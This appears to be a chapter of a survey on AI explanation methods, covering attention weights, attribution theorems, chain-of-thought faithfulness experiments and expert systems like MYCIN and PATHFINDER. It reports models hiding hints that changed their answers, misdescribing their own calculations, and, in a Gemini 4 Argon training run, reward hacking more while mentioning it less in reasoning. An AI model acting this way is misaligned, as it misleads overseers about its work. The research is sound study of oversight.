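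### The dispute over attention

Some language networks compute a kind of highlighting as part of their normal work. They turn each word into a list of numbers *h*ᵢ, which also reflects the words around it. An attention layer then gives each word a weight *a*ᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the sum

*h* = *a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂ + …

The last layer makes its prediction from *h*. Many researchers had treated the weights as a measure of how important each word was.

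Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two conditions for calling attention weights a faithful explanation. They should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither condition held consistently. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In one negative review, the attention weights favoured the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that favoured "was" and left the prediction unchanged, and argued that the two words couldn't both be responsible.

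In a simpler network, where each *h*ᵢ reflects only one word, the correlation rose to about 0.65. A likely reason is that the first network's numbers for "was" already contained information about neighbouring words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had inserted these weights separately for each review into a network that had not learned to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, though the weights usually couldn't differ as much as Jain and Wallace's had.

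They then gave the weights to a simple model that considers each word on its own. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to produce different ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words were useful for the task. But this doesn't show which words the original network used, because a word can be useful for judging reviews without affecting a particular prediction.

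Much of the dispute is about whether an explanation must be faithful or only plausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention provides one explanation, not necessarily the only one. If an explanation only needs to be plausible, a second one doesn't discredit the first, and researchers should ask people to judge how plausible an explanation is. If it must be faithful, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that Jain and Wallace's second condition is reasonable. They also say their own alternative networks should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one true account, so the two papers are closer on faithfulness than their titles suggest.

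Attention weights accurately record one step in the calculation but, like MYCIN's running totals, they can mislead a reader who takes them as a measure of how much the result depended on a given input.

Later evidence gives little support for reading attention weights as importance. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the weights in trained networks and concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe guide. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The network was more than 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles, yet they received 8.6% of the attention, little more than their 7.9% share of the words.

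*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a similar problem in a language model told not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the mention of that word in the instructions received an average of 1.1% of the attention when the model used the word and 1.2% when it did not. These averages could hide differences in particular parts of the network, but a user could not tell from them whether the instruction had worked.

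### What the scores don't imply

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that, in general, a positive score from integrated gradients or SHAP doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the model's output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that changing the feature would have no effect. The same is true of other methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, provided that when two models are added together, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the two models.

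A model with only one input, the patient's temperature, shows why. Suppose the output is 0 at a baseline of 37°C and 1 at the patient's 39°C. Integrated gradients gives temperature a score of 1, the total change in output. The score would be the same whether the output rose or fell above 39°C. If the output were 0 at both temperatures, the score would be 0, even if a slightly higher temperature would raise the output sharply.

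Some feature attribution remains useful despite the theorems. The plain gradient, which they treat separately, shows what a very small change to the input would do. If someone already knows that a model is a weighted sum, integrated gradients reveals the weight of every feature that differs from the baseline. Researchers can also change a feature and rerun the model, or design a method for one specific question. The paper gives an example that detects reliance on spurious features.

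*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result, which the proof checker Lean has verified. When two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models may rank them in opposite orders. One training run at the hospital might produce a model that relies mainly on the hour of the blood test, and another a model that relies mainly on fever. A single ranking that puts one feature above the other can't be faithful to both models. A developer could avoid the conflict by reporting the two features as tied.

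### When explanations disagree

Users often encounter these problems when two methods give different explanations for the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed encountered such disagreements in their daily work. The paper left a systematic study of the causes to future research.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the earlier example of a score that stops rising, the gradient was 0 because it measures the effect of a small change, while integrated gradients gave 1 because it measures the total change from the baseline. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to how methods fill in hidden features and how they divide credit among features that act together. A single method can also give different answers when its settings change, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based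 xAI* (2026) describes for flood detection from radar images.

Explanations can also differ because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used 20 datasets to compare pairs of models that made the same prediction. In 76.8% of the pairs, the models differed on at least one of their three most important features. In census data, for example, sex could be among the top three features for one model but not for the other, so someone checking for discrimination would notice it in only one of the two explanations. If the models do use different features, faithful explanations should disagree, and forcing them to agree would make at least one of them false.

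### Places in the input, but no rule

Even a perfectly faithful saliency map gives less information than a rule trace. Under MYCIN's Rule 009, there is strong evidence that an organism is *Neisseria* if it is gram-negative and a coccus. A map of this decision would highlight the stain and the shape. Unlike the printed rule, it wouldn't show whether the rule needed both features or only one, or which other stains or shapes would have led to the same conclusion.

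A map of a photograph is even harder to interpret, because the viewer must also decide what the highlighted pixels represent. If the bright area around a husky led to the answer "wolf", the classifier may have responded to snow, to any pale background or to the absence of trees. The map doesn't distinguish between these, so the viewer has to guess the rule, whereas MYCIN showed its users the rule but not the reason for it.

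## Chains of thought: text that is both working and report

A chain of thought appears to supply the rule that a saliency map leaves out. When asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm, a typical model writes that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, or 13 cm, and then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show why people take such text for a record of how the model reached its answer.

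The text can also be part of how the model reached its answer, which is not true of a saliency map or a surrogate. A language model runs its network once for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and everything it has written so far is part of the input. Once it has written "13", it can use that number in the next step instead of finding the third side and the perimeter at once. Similarly, when MYCIN's Rule 037 concluded that an organism's category was Enterobacteriaceae, the program stored the conclusion, and Rule 003 could then use it.

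But MYCIN's rules could influence one another only through stored conclusions that the program could print. A language model can use the question as well as its own text, and its network does billions of calculations before each new token. It might therefore get 30 without using the 13 it wrote, or respond to something in the question that it never mentions. Training does little to prevent this. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) notes that the current way of training reasoning models, which write a long chain before they reply, rewards neither correct intermediate steps nor a full account of the reasoning.

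### Two early tests

Most later experiments build on two papers from 2023. In one of them, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues tested whether the text of the chain affects the answer. They cut each chain short after every sentence in turn and had the model answer from what remained. If a model gives the same answer after one sentence as after six, the other five probably made no difference. They call such reasoning post-hoc because the model wrote it after the conclusion was settled.

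They add that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. A model might solve the triangle inside its network by the usual steps and then write those steps down correctly. A chain that affects the answer can also be unfaithful, because it may omit another influence. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports results that fit the view that a chain can be faithful even when the model didn't need it. When models already leaned strongly towards an answer, they mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain, but unfaithful chains were more common when they leaned only weakly.

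In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues looked for influences on models' answers that their chains of thought left out. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' chains of thought argued for the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the pattern.

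The blogger nostalgebraist, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, takes this result as evidence against the simple view that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. The pattern changed the answers without appearing in the text, so some of its influence seems to have bypassed the text. But the pattern could also have acted through the text, by biasing the arguments towards B, and later experiments found both kinds of influence.

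### Hints that change the answer

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models the hint test described earlier, using multiple-choice questions. Besides the professor's opinion, the hints included answers placed in data attached to the question or in grading code.

Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% and DeepSeek R1 about 39% of the time. They also describe a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model calculated a cosine of 0.8, rewrote it as 4/5, and concluded that the answer was 4. A student reading this would learn false mathematics without finding out about the hint.

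A switch to the hinted answer doesn't prove that the hint caused the switch. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) makes this objection to Anthropic's tests. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included hints to the correct answers, a researcher could have counted all 16 as cases where the model used a hint and concealed it.

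Chen and colleagues corrected for guessing, but METR points out that their correction assumes a model is equally likely to guess any option. A model that has ruled out two of four options has a one in two chance of guessing the right one. This problem mainly affects hints that point to correct answers, because a model is less likely to arrive at a particular wrong answer without the hint.

The percentages also vary a good deal with the details of the test. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had put its faithfulness at 60% when the hint was the professor's opinion and 0% when it was the grading code, and METR found that such figures changed with how the prompt presented the hint. In another experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. An earlier DeepSeek model without the reasoning training mentioned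 them only 7% of the time, and the gap between 7% and 59% suggests that the training helped.

Part of the variation comes from the judge, usually another language model that classifies whether the chain acknowledges the hint. When researchers later ran two judges on the same R1 chains, the newer judge gave a much higher faithfulness rate than the older one, whose rate was close to Chen and colleagues' figure. Nobody had an independent set of correct labels to check which judge was right.

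In 2026, researchers repeated the experiment on 30 newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and all of them sometimes switched to a wrong answer because of a hint. The GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often and rarely mentioned the hint. All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. That gap fell to 19 points when the researchers removed questions that a model could sometimes get right without a hint, so METR's objection accounts for a large part of it. Many of the newest models show only a summary of their reasoning, so their scores apply to the summary.

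### The same question, both ways round

Hint experiments can't show how often chains of thought mislead when no hint has been planted. Arcuschin and colleagues instead used ordinary factual questions and asked each one in both directions. For example, they asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, so the correct answers are "no" and "yes".

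Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the first question correctly in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. It also answered "no" to the second question in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it wrote that the two places are on different continents, so neither is south of the other in any practical sense. Each argument might seem plausible on its own, but a model that applied either consistently would not have produced both chains.

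A single inconsistent pair could be an accident. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore collected ten answers to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions.
- The model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5% across all questions of the same type, such as which of two books is longer.
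- The question it did worse on was one where this leaning pointed to the wrong answer.

Suppose a model leans towards "no" on questions about book length. If it gets nine of ten answers right when the correct answer is "no", but only two of ten right when swapping the books makes the correct answer "yes", the pair of questions counts as a case of unfaithfulness. The leaning towards "no" would then explain the eight wrong answers, yet it doesn't appear in the model's chains of thought.

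Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. Reasoning models generally did better. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed 1,024 tokens for reasoning, had two unfaithful pairs (0.04%). Its rate rose slightly when the researchers allowed it 64,000 tokens. With the smaller allowance the model had often declined to answer for lack of information, but with the larger one it sometimes invented facts that supported an answer.

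These rates are lower than the 3.2% to 19.6% reported in earlier versions of the paper. Much of the apparent unfaithfulness had come from ambiguous questions, which had two defensible answers. The later version excludes more of these questions and estimates that about 2% of those remaining are ambiguous.

The contradictions could have an innocent cause, since changing the word order might change which facts the model recalls, and its written reasoning might then accurately show how it got from those facts to its answer. In one common pattern, a model gave a film two different release dates, each supporting the answer it came with. Among models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 52% of these pairs involved changed facts alone, so faulty recall might explain many of them. But in a median of 18%, the model used the same facts and changed its argument, as Gemini did with "south".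 Arcuschin and colleagues also found what they regard as preliminary evidence of the leaning in the models' internal numbers before the reasoning began.

Two of the models took part in both kinds of experiment, with very different results:

| Model | Chains that acknowledged a hint the model had followed | Unfaithful pairs of ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 25% | 0.04% |
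| DeepSeek R1 | about 39% | 0.37% |

The first column covers only cases where a hint seems to have changed the answer, so every chain had something to leave out. The second column covers all pairs, including many where the model had learned the facts, and it detects a hidden influence only if that influence makes the model contradict itself. The 0.04% rate therefore shows that this kind of contradiction is rare in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers to simple factual questions, not that the model's chains include nearly everything that affects them.

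A chain can also misreport the work behind a correct answer. Arcuschin and colleagues tested six models on problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. One problem asks for which whole numbers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning, found a solution for *n* = 1 and tried a single set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed. It then reached the correct answer by writing that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every larger *n*, though the chain contains no such examination.

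*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) treats such broken chains as a separate kind of unfaithfulness from reasoning made up to support an answer the model has already chosen. The Putnam case may be both. The model could have guessed, or its internal computation could have provided better grounds that it did not write down. In a separate conversation, the same model classified the step as invalid, so it was probably able to recognize the error.

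### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare what a model writes about its method with evidence from inside the network. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. These graphs map the internal features that contribute to an output and how those features affect one another.

The network handled different aspects of 36 + 59 at the same time. One part estimated the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60. Another determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, these results gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

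The model gave this description after the answer, so the description could not have helped produce the answer. If the model had written out the carrying first, it could have used the 5 and the carried 1 in the next step, and the same words might have been a fairly accurate account. The case is therefore good evidence that a model can misdescribe a calculation it has just done internally, but weaker evidence about chains that come before an answer. An attribution graph is also a simplified picture of the network and, like other explanations, needs to be checked by changing the parts it identifies.

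Human experts do something similar when they give a textbook reason for a judgement they made by other means. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by taking 1 from 36 + 60 may still teach a child to carry. The model's description of carrying teaches addition just as well, because anyone who follows it will get 95. But it doesn't show where the model is likely to go wrong. A person who forgets to carry gets 85, while a network that combines a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit may make quite different mistakes.

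A model's training data probably includes thousands of explanations of how to carry digits in addition, but none of how the model's own network adds. By contrast, the expert system MYCIN could print its own steps because its explanation routines had access to them, but it had no textbook account to print instead.

### Does a chain of thought explain?

Barez and colleagues conclude from this kind of evidence that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model. They sampled 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and found that 244 presented them as a way to interpret a model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medicine. They object to treating an untested chain as evidence of how the model works, but they don't want people to stop using chains, which help users follow and check an answer.

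Barez and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly than Jacovi and Goldberg. They require the written steps to follow sound standards of reasoning, affect the answer, and disclose all the relevant causes. The first condition doesn't fit the question of what produced an output. In the earlier hospital example, a chain that gave the hour of the blood test as the reason for intensive care would be an accurate report, but it would be unfaithful by their definition because the reasoning is medically unsound.

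Unsound steps can still show that a chain is a poor record. Barez and colleagues give the example of a chain that calculates a triangle's third side as 16 cm, then adds 13 cm in the final step and reaches the right answer. The model can't have got that answer from the 16 cm figure. A reader can find this fault without access to the network, but can't tell from the text alone when a model has ignored a correct step. The dispute is mainly about the other two conditions: whether the steps affect the answer and whether they disclose its causes.

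Zaman and Srivastava accept that chains leave things out. In their own hint tests, at least 80% of the chains did not mention a hint that had changed the answer, and nearly all omitted it when it was in the formatting or metadata. But they dispute the conclusion that the model has already reached its answer and such chains have no effect on it. They tested this with causal mediation analysis, which separates the influence that passes through the text from the influence that bypasses it.

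They start with a question *x* and the chain *c* that the model writes for it. They then add a hint to get *x*ₕ, for which the model writes a new chain *c*ₕ. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, the two effects are:

direct effect = the average of *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = the average of *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The direct effect is the change in *p* when the hint is added to the prompt but the model's chain from the run without the hint is kept. The indirect effect is the change in *p* when the hint is left out of the prompt but the chain is replaced with the one the model wrote with the hint present. If *p* starts at 0.10 and adding the hint alone raises it to 0.40, the direct effect is 0.30. If swapping the chain alone raises *p* from 0.10 to 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.25, even if the new chain never mentions the hint.

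When the hint was the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in every combination of model and task, though its size relative to the direct effect varied. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was an answer written in the metadata. The indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the correct options in the worked examples and the hinted option in the question itself. They suggest that a model can copy an answer straight from the metadata but uses a subtler hint as it reasons.

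So the text does take part in the computation, but that doesn't make it a good report. Suppose a garage owner tells a mechanic that the fault is probably the fuel filter, and the mechanic then looks mainly for signs of a clogged filter. The signs he lists did lead him to his diagnosis, but a driver who reads the list will take it for an independent finding and overestimate the evidence. The same problem arises when a hint affects a model's answer by shaping a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint. This may be harder to detect than a chain that has no effect on the answer.

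Zaman and Srivastava's other evidence is mixed. When they replaced whole chains with three dots, the models gave the same answer in most cases. The answer changed in roughly 20% to 40% of cases for one model given the professor's opinion, but generally in fewer than 20% for the other two. The figures of over 50% mentioned earlier come from a more lenient test, in which they trained the model to forget individual steps and passed the chain if forgetting any one of them changed the answer the model gave without a chain. They tested only three models, with between 3 and 8 billion weights, and no reasoning models.

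METR defends chains of thought on different grounds, describing them as a scratchpad that a model uses when a task is too long to do without writing down intermediate steps. A model can copy an answer from a hint such as grading code without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear in its chain. If the hint is itself a puzzle, the model is more likely to need the chain to solve it.

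To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an email exchange about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8, with a remark that adding 4 to the solution gives the target answer. The model had to work out 8 + 3 + 4 = 15. METR attached the clues to mathematics problems that each model had failed in ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

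METR also measured whether a model could solve each clue without writing any reasoning. The three clues it copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were easy enough for every model to solve this way. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not solve without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the chain plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

That result depends on a generous definition, under which a chain passes if it either shows every major step or mentions the clue. In METR's example, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A chain that attributes the multiplication to a dream and then correctly works out 23 would pass because it shows the steps. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, the chain is fairly complete about the arithmetic but unsound about its source. When METR required the chain to mention the clue, models often failed even on difficult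 clues.

For many purposes the steps are enough. METR gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the chain and the answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the first model had used a clue. It correctly classified 99.3% of the runs that used one and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on the easy clues that chains often failed to mention. A chain can thus contain evidence of an influence it doesn't report, perhaps because the lack of a real solution suggests that the answer came from elsewhere. The test was somewhat artificial, since the prompts pushed the models to use the clues. The runs with and without clues also used different problems and prompts, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

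METR's argument reconciles much of the evidence. Models often failed to mention Chen and colleagues' hints, which they could use without written working, but almost always wrote out the steps for METR's harder clues, which required it. However, many of the facts that matter to someone affected by a decision are also simple enough for a model to use without writing out its reasoning. METR gives the example of an applicant's sex or race when a model reads a CV, and the hour of the blood test would be another. The absence of such a fact from the chain is therefore poor evidence that it played no part.

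Some people would accept an unfaithful chain as long as it was useful. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a diagnosis by matching a patient to similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor could use the explanation to check the diagnosis. Kühn and Birk defended RIETO on the same grounds, and the weakness is the same. Even if the textbook argument supports the diagnosis, the doctor may not learn from it that the model will fail on patients unlike those in its data.

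According to Arcuschin and colleagues, Nostalgebraist defends chains of thought on the grounds that other ways of explaining models also have trouble with faithfulness and are less expressive. The record of saliency maps and surrogates supports this. A reader of a chain can at least look for contradictions, missing steps and invented facts. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore recommend using chains to find reasons to distrust an answer, and advise against using them to certify that it is right.

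### A penalty applied to the wrong text

Developers can also make chains of thought less faithful through training. Google reported an accidental case in October 2026, when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run meant to discourage a model from reward hacking, which is scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a model might write a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected results. By mistake, the penalty for reward hacking also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

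Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, states that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

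A rough calculation shows what these figures mean together. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that their number grew by the same 26% as the suspicious features:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Hacking terms in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, so a reader who relied on them would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half. In this calculation, hacking rose by a quarter, and the number of shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. The number it mentioned fell by only about 10%, so it may have learned to mention many of its shortcuts more briefly or in milder words.

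Google compared this with a similar run in which the part of training that assigned penalties no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused their decline in the first run. The reported comparison covers only the mentions, so the rise in the shortcuts themselves may have had another cause. Both runs were small and were not part of training any product, and at the end of the first, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts.

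Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. MYCIN's builders could reword the English version of a rule without changing the rule, and everyone involved would have known the rule was the same. Penalizing a chain of thought can also change little more than the wording, but the developers may believe they have changed the model's behaviour.

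The same risk arises if developers reward reasoning because people like it. Jacovi and Goldberg give a similar warning about components trained on human explanations. A chain of thought has some connection to the model's computation when the model needs the text to reach its answer. Google's figures suggest that training can weaken this connection, because the model could use the shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning.

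## What the expert-system remedies offer now

When an expert system gave poor explanations, its builders usually changed the program as well as the explanations. Some moved decisions into rules that the program could print, reorganized its reasoning so that users could follow it, or stored its authors' original reasons in it. Others left the program alone and built the explanation separately. These approaches all have modern counterparts, but most guarantee less when a learned model does part of the work.

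### Letting a readable model decide

MYCIN's traces were faithful because the program printed the same rules that decided the case. Rudin's recommendation to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions applies this idea to models that learn from data. A short decision tree is one such model. Another is an additive model, which works out a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up:

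score = *b* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(temperature) + …

Training sets the starting value *b* and the shape of each *f*, but a doctor can see each *f* plotted as a curve. To explain a patient's score, the program lists the value it took from each curve. The program calculates the score from these same values, whereas LIME's numbers come from an approximation of the model it explains.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a model of this type to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. This pattern was real, because hospitals treated these patients so urgently that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have sent home people who needed that urgent care. Asthma had its own term in the model, so doctors could find the problem and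 remove the term. Researchers on an earlier project had found the same pattern in learned rules. They decided not to use a more accurate neural network on patients, since it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

The readable model was about as accurate as the less readable methods in the comparison, but it shared a limitation with MYCIN's rules. The asthma term showed how asthma affected the model's predictions, but only someone who knew how hospitals treat such patients could work out why the pattern existed and why it was dangerous.

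Additive models and small trees also need features that mean something individually. A doctor can judge a curve for age, but not one for the brightness of a single pixel. Some medical systems therefore use a language model to turn written notes into a table first. One of these, TEMED-LLM, then makes its prediction with logistic regression, a decision tree or XGBoost. Sim and Chen's *Critique of impure reason* credits it with interpretability from end to end, which is too generous. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many trees, often hundreds, and nobody can read those as they would a single tree. A doctor can check the table against the notes, but can't see why the language model recorded one symptom and left out another.

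### Rules written by a language model

A language model can also write the rules and leave the decision to an ordinary program. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates the question into a program in a language such as Python, with comments in English, and a conventional interpreter or solver runs it to get the answer.

For the triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm, the program would square both numbers, add the squares, take the square root and add up the three sides, and the interpreter would return 30. If the language model had mistakenly written 16 for the third side, the interpreter would return 33. The interpreter could not silently substitute the correct value of 13, as the model did in the faulty chain of thought that Barez and colleagues describe.

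Lyu and colleagues found that this method was more accurate than ordinary chains of thought on nine of ten sets of test questions, so the guarantee did not reduce accuracy overall. They tested models that are now several generations old, and the advantage may not hold for current reasoning models.

Sim and Chen propose a similar design for medicine. A language model extracts diagnostic rules from published clinical algorithms, and a symbolic solver applies them to the patient and prints each inference. They illustrate symbolic reasoning with three rules, which in simplified form are:

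1. If the patient has raised pressure in the skull, blurred vision and nausea, infer a serious problem inside the skull.
2. If a CT scan shows no bleeding or swelling, rule out causes that involve bleeding.
3. If both of these conclusions hold, suspect a stroke caused by a blocked artery.

Suppose a radiologist writes that there is no obvious bleeding but that the patient moved and blurred the images. If a language model records this as "no bleeding", the solver will rule out a bleed and suggest a blocked artery. The solver's trace will correctly report each step it took, but it will not show how the language model mistakenly turned an uncertain finding into a definite one.

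MYCIN had a similar weak point. In the consultation about J. Smith, it inferred that the patient was not taking steroids from the doctor's "no" to a broad question. But the doctor had typed that "no" and could recognize it in the trace. In the newer design, the doctor may never have seen the sentence that the language model translated, and has to compare the trace with the original report to find the error.

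Hidden influences can also enter when a language model writes the program. If a professor's opinion appears beside the question, the model may write a program that leads to the professor's answer. In the terms of Zaman and Srivastava's analysis, the opinion has no direct effect on the answer, because the solver receives only the program. It can have an indirect effect through the program, which need not mention the professor. Researchers could test for this by comparing the programs written with and without the opinion, as they do with chains of thought.

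The guarantee also depends on a real solver supplying the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, FLARE, in which a language model writes a program in the logic language Prolog and simulates running it. Comparing the simulation with a real run can expose invented steps, but it can't show whether the program translated the question well.

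A hospital could reduce the unexplained part by fixing the rules in advance. If specialists checked a set of rules extracted from a guideline and the solver used those rules for every patient, the language model would only have to read each patient's record. But the hospital would still face the old difficulty of fitting medicine into rules. Sim and Chen write that the explanations from one hybrid, ArgMed-Agents, match those of fully transparent, knowledge-based systems, but they note that its restricted responses don't match real cases. They describe another hybrid, DR.KNOWS, as particularly fragile when data are missing.

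### Changing the reasoning so that people can follow it

Some expert systems reasoned well but in a way that users found strange. PATHFINDER, which a team from Stanford and the University of Southern California began in 1983, helped pathologists diagnose lymph-node diseases from tissue under a microscope. It used probability theory, partly because programs that imitate experts also copy their mistakes (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992, *Toward Normative Expert Systems*). But *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, by Lacave and Díez, notes that this kind of reasoning is harder to explain than reasoning that imitates people.

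After a pathologist entered some features of the tissue, PATHFINDER listed the possible diseases with their probabilities and recommended which feature to look for next. Early versions chose the feature expected to provide the most information and treated each of about 60 diseases separately. *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) reports that users found this confusing. Pathologists thought about groups of similar diseases and preferred to move between parts of the problem in particular orders. The project team collected several such groupings from pathologists and let users choose which one the program applied.

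In a hypothetical case, four diseases are equally likely, two benign and two malignant. Feature X perfectly separates one benign and one malignant disease from the other two. Feature Y is present in 90% of patients with a benign disease and 10% of those with a malignant one.

| | Feature X | Feature Y |
|---|---|---|
| What it separates | Two mixed pairs | Benign from malignant |
| Information gained | 1.00 bit | 0.53 bits |

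A program that chooses questions to maximize information will ask about X, and a pathologist may wonder why. A program that first tries to separate benign from malignant diseases will ask about Y, and can truthfully give that as its reason. If the first program gave the same reason for asking about X, the explanation would be false. The second program's explanation is faithful and understandable, but the program gets about half as much information from its question and may need more questions to reach a diagnosis.

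Eric Horvitz, a member of the team, called this general approach "controlled degradation" of a formal system in *Toward a Science of Expert Systems* (1986). In *Heuristic Abstraction in the Decision-Theoretic Pathfinder System* (Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues, 1989), the team says the groupings add flexibility because they let a doctor look at the same diagnosis in several ways. Both descriptions are fair. A degradation that the user selects and can reverse is much easier to defend than one the designers build in permanently.

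The evaluation in the 1989 update shows how harmful a different simplification was, though the update doesn't quantify the harm from the groupings. One version of PATHFINDER treated all features as independent once the disease was known, so its explanations could simply count each finding separately. Suppose two diseases are equally likely, and each of two findings is four times as common in the first disease. If the findings are independent given the disease, the odds become 16 to 1 in favour of the first disease, a probability of 94%. If the second finding always accompanies the first, it adds no information, and the correct odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

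A community pathologist described 53 cases to this version and to one that allowed for such connections. An expert rated the simpler version's probabilities 7.99 out of 10 on average, against 8.94 for the other. The team also estimated the harm from each version's diagnoses in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death), which averaged 340 for the simpler version and 16 for the other. At the expert's rate of $20 per micromort, the difference is worth about $6,000 per case. The difference in harm is less certain than the difference in ratings, because harm varied enormously between cases and chance alone would produce so large a difference about 7% of the time. Heckerman and colleagues made the simplifying assumption for practical reasons, not to make the system easier to explain, but a model that people can follow more easily may lose accuracy in the same way.

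PATHFINDER could also explain a recommendation with a graph, without changing its probabilities. In an example from the 1992 article, it recommends looking for monocytoid cells, and the graph shows how each possible observation would change the relative probability of the two most likely diseases. Finding the cells would make early AIDS much more likely relative to a benign overgrowth of the lymph node, while their absence would make it slightly less likely. The graph is faithful to the program's probabilities, but it leaves out the effect on every other disease.

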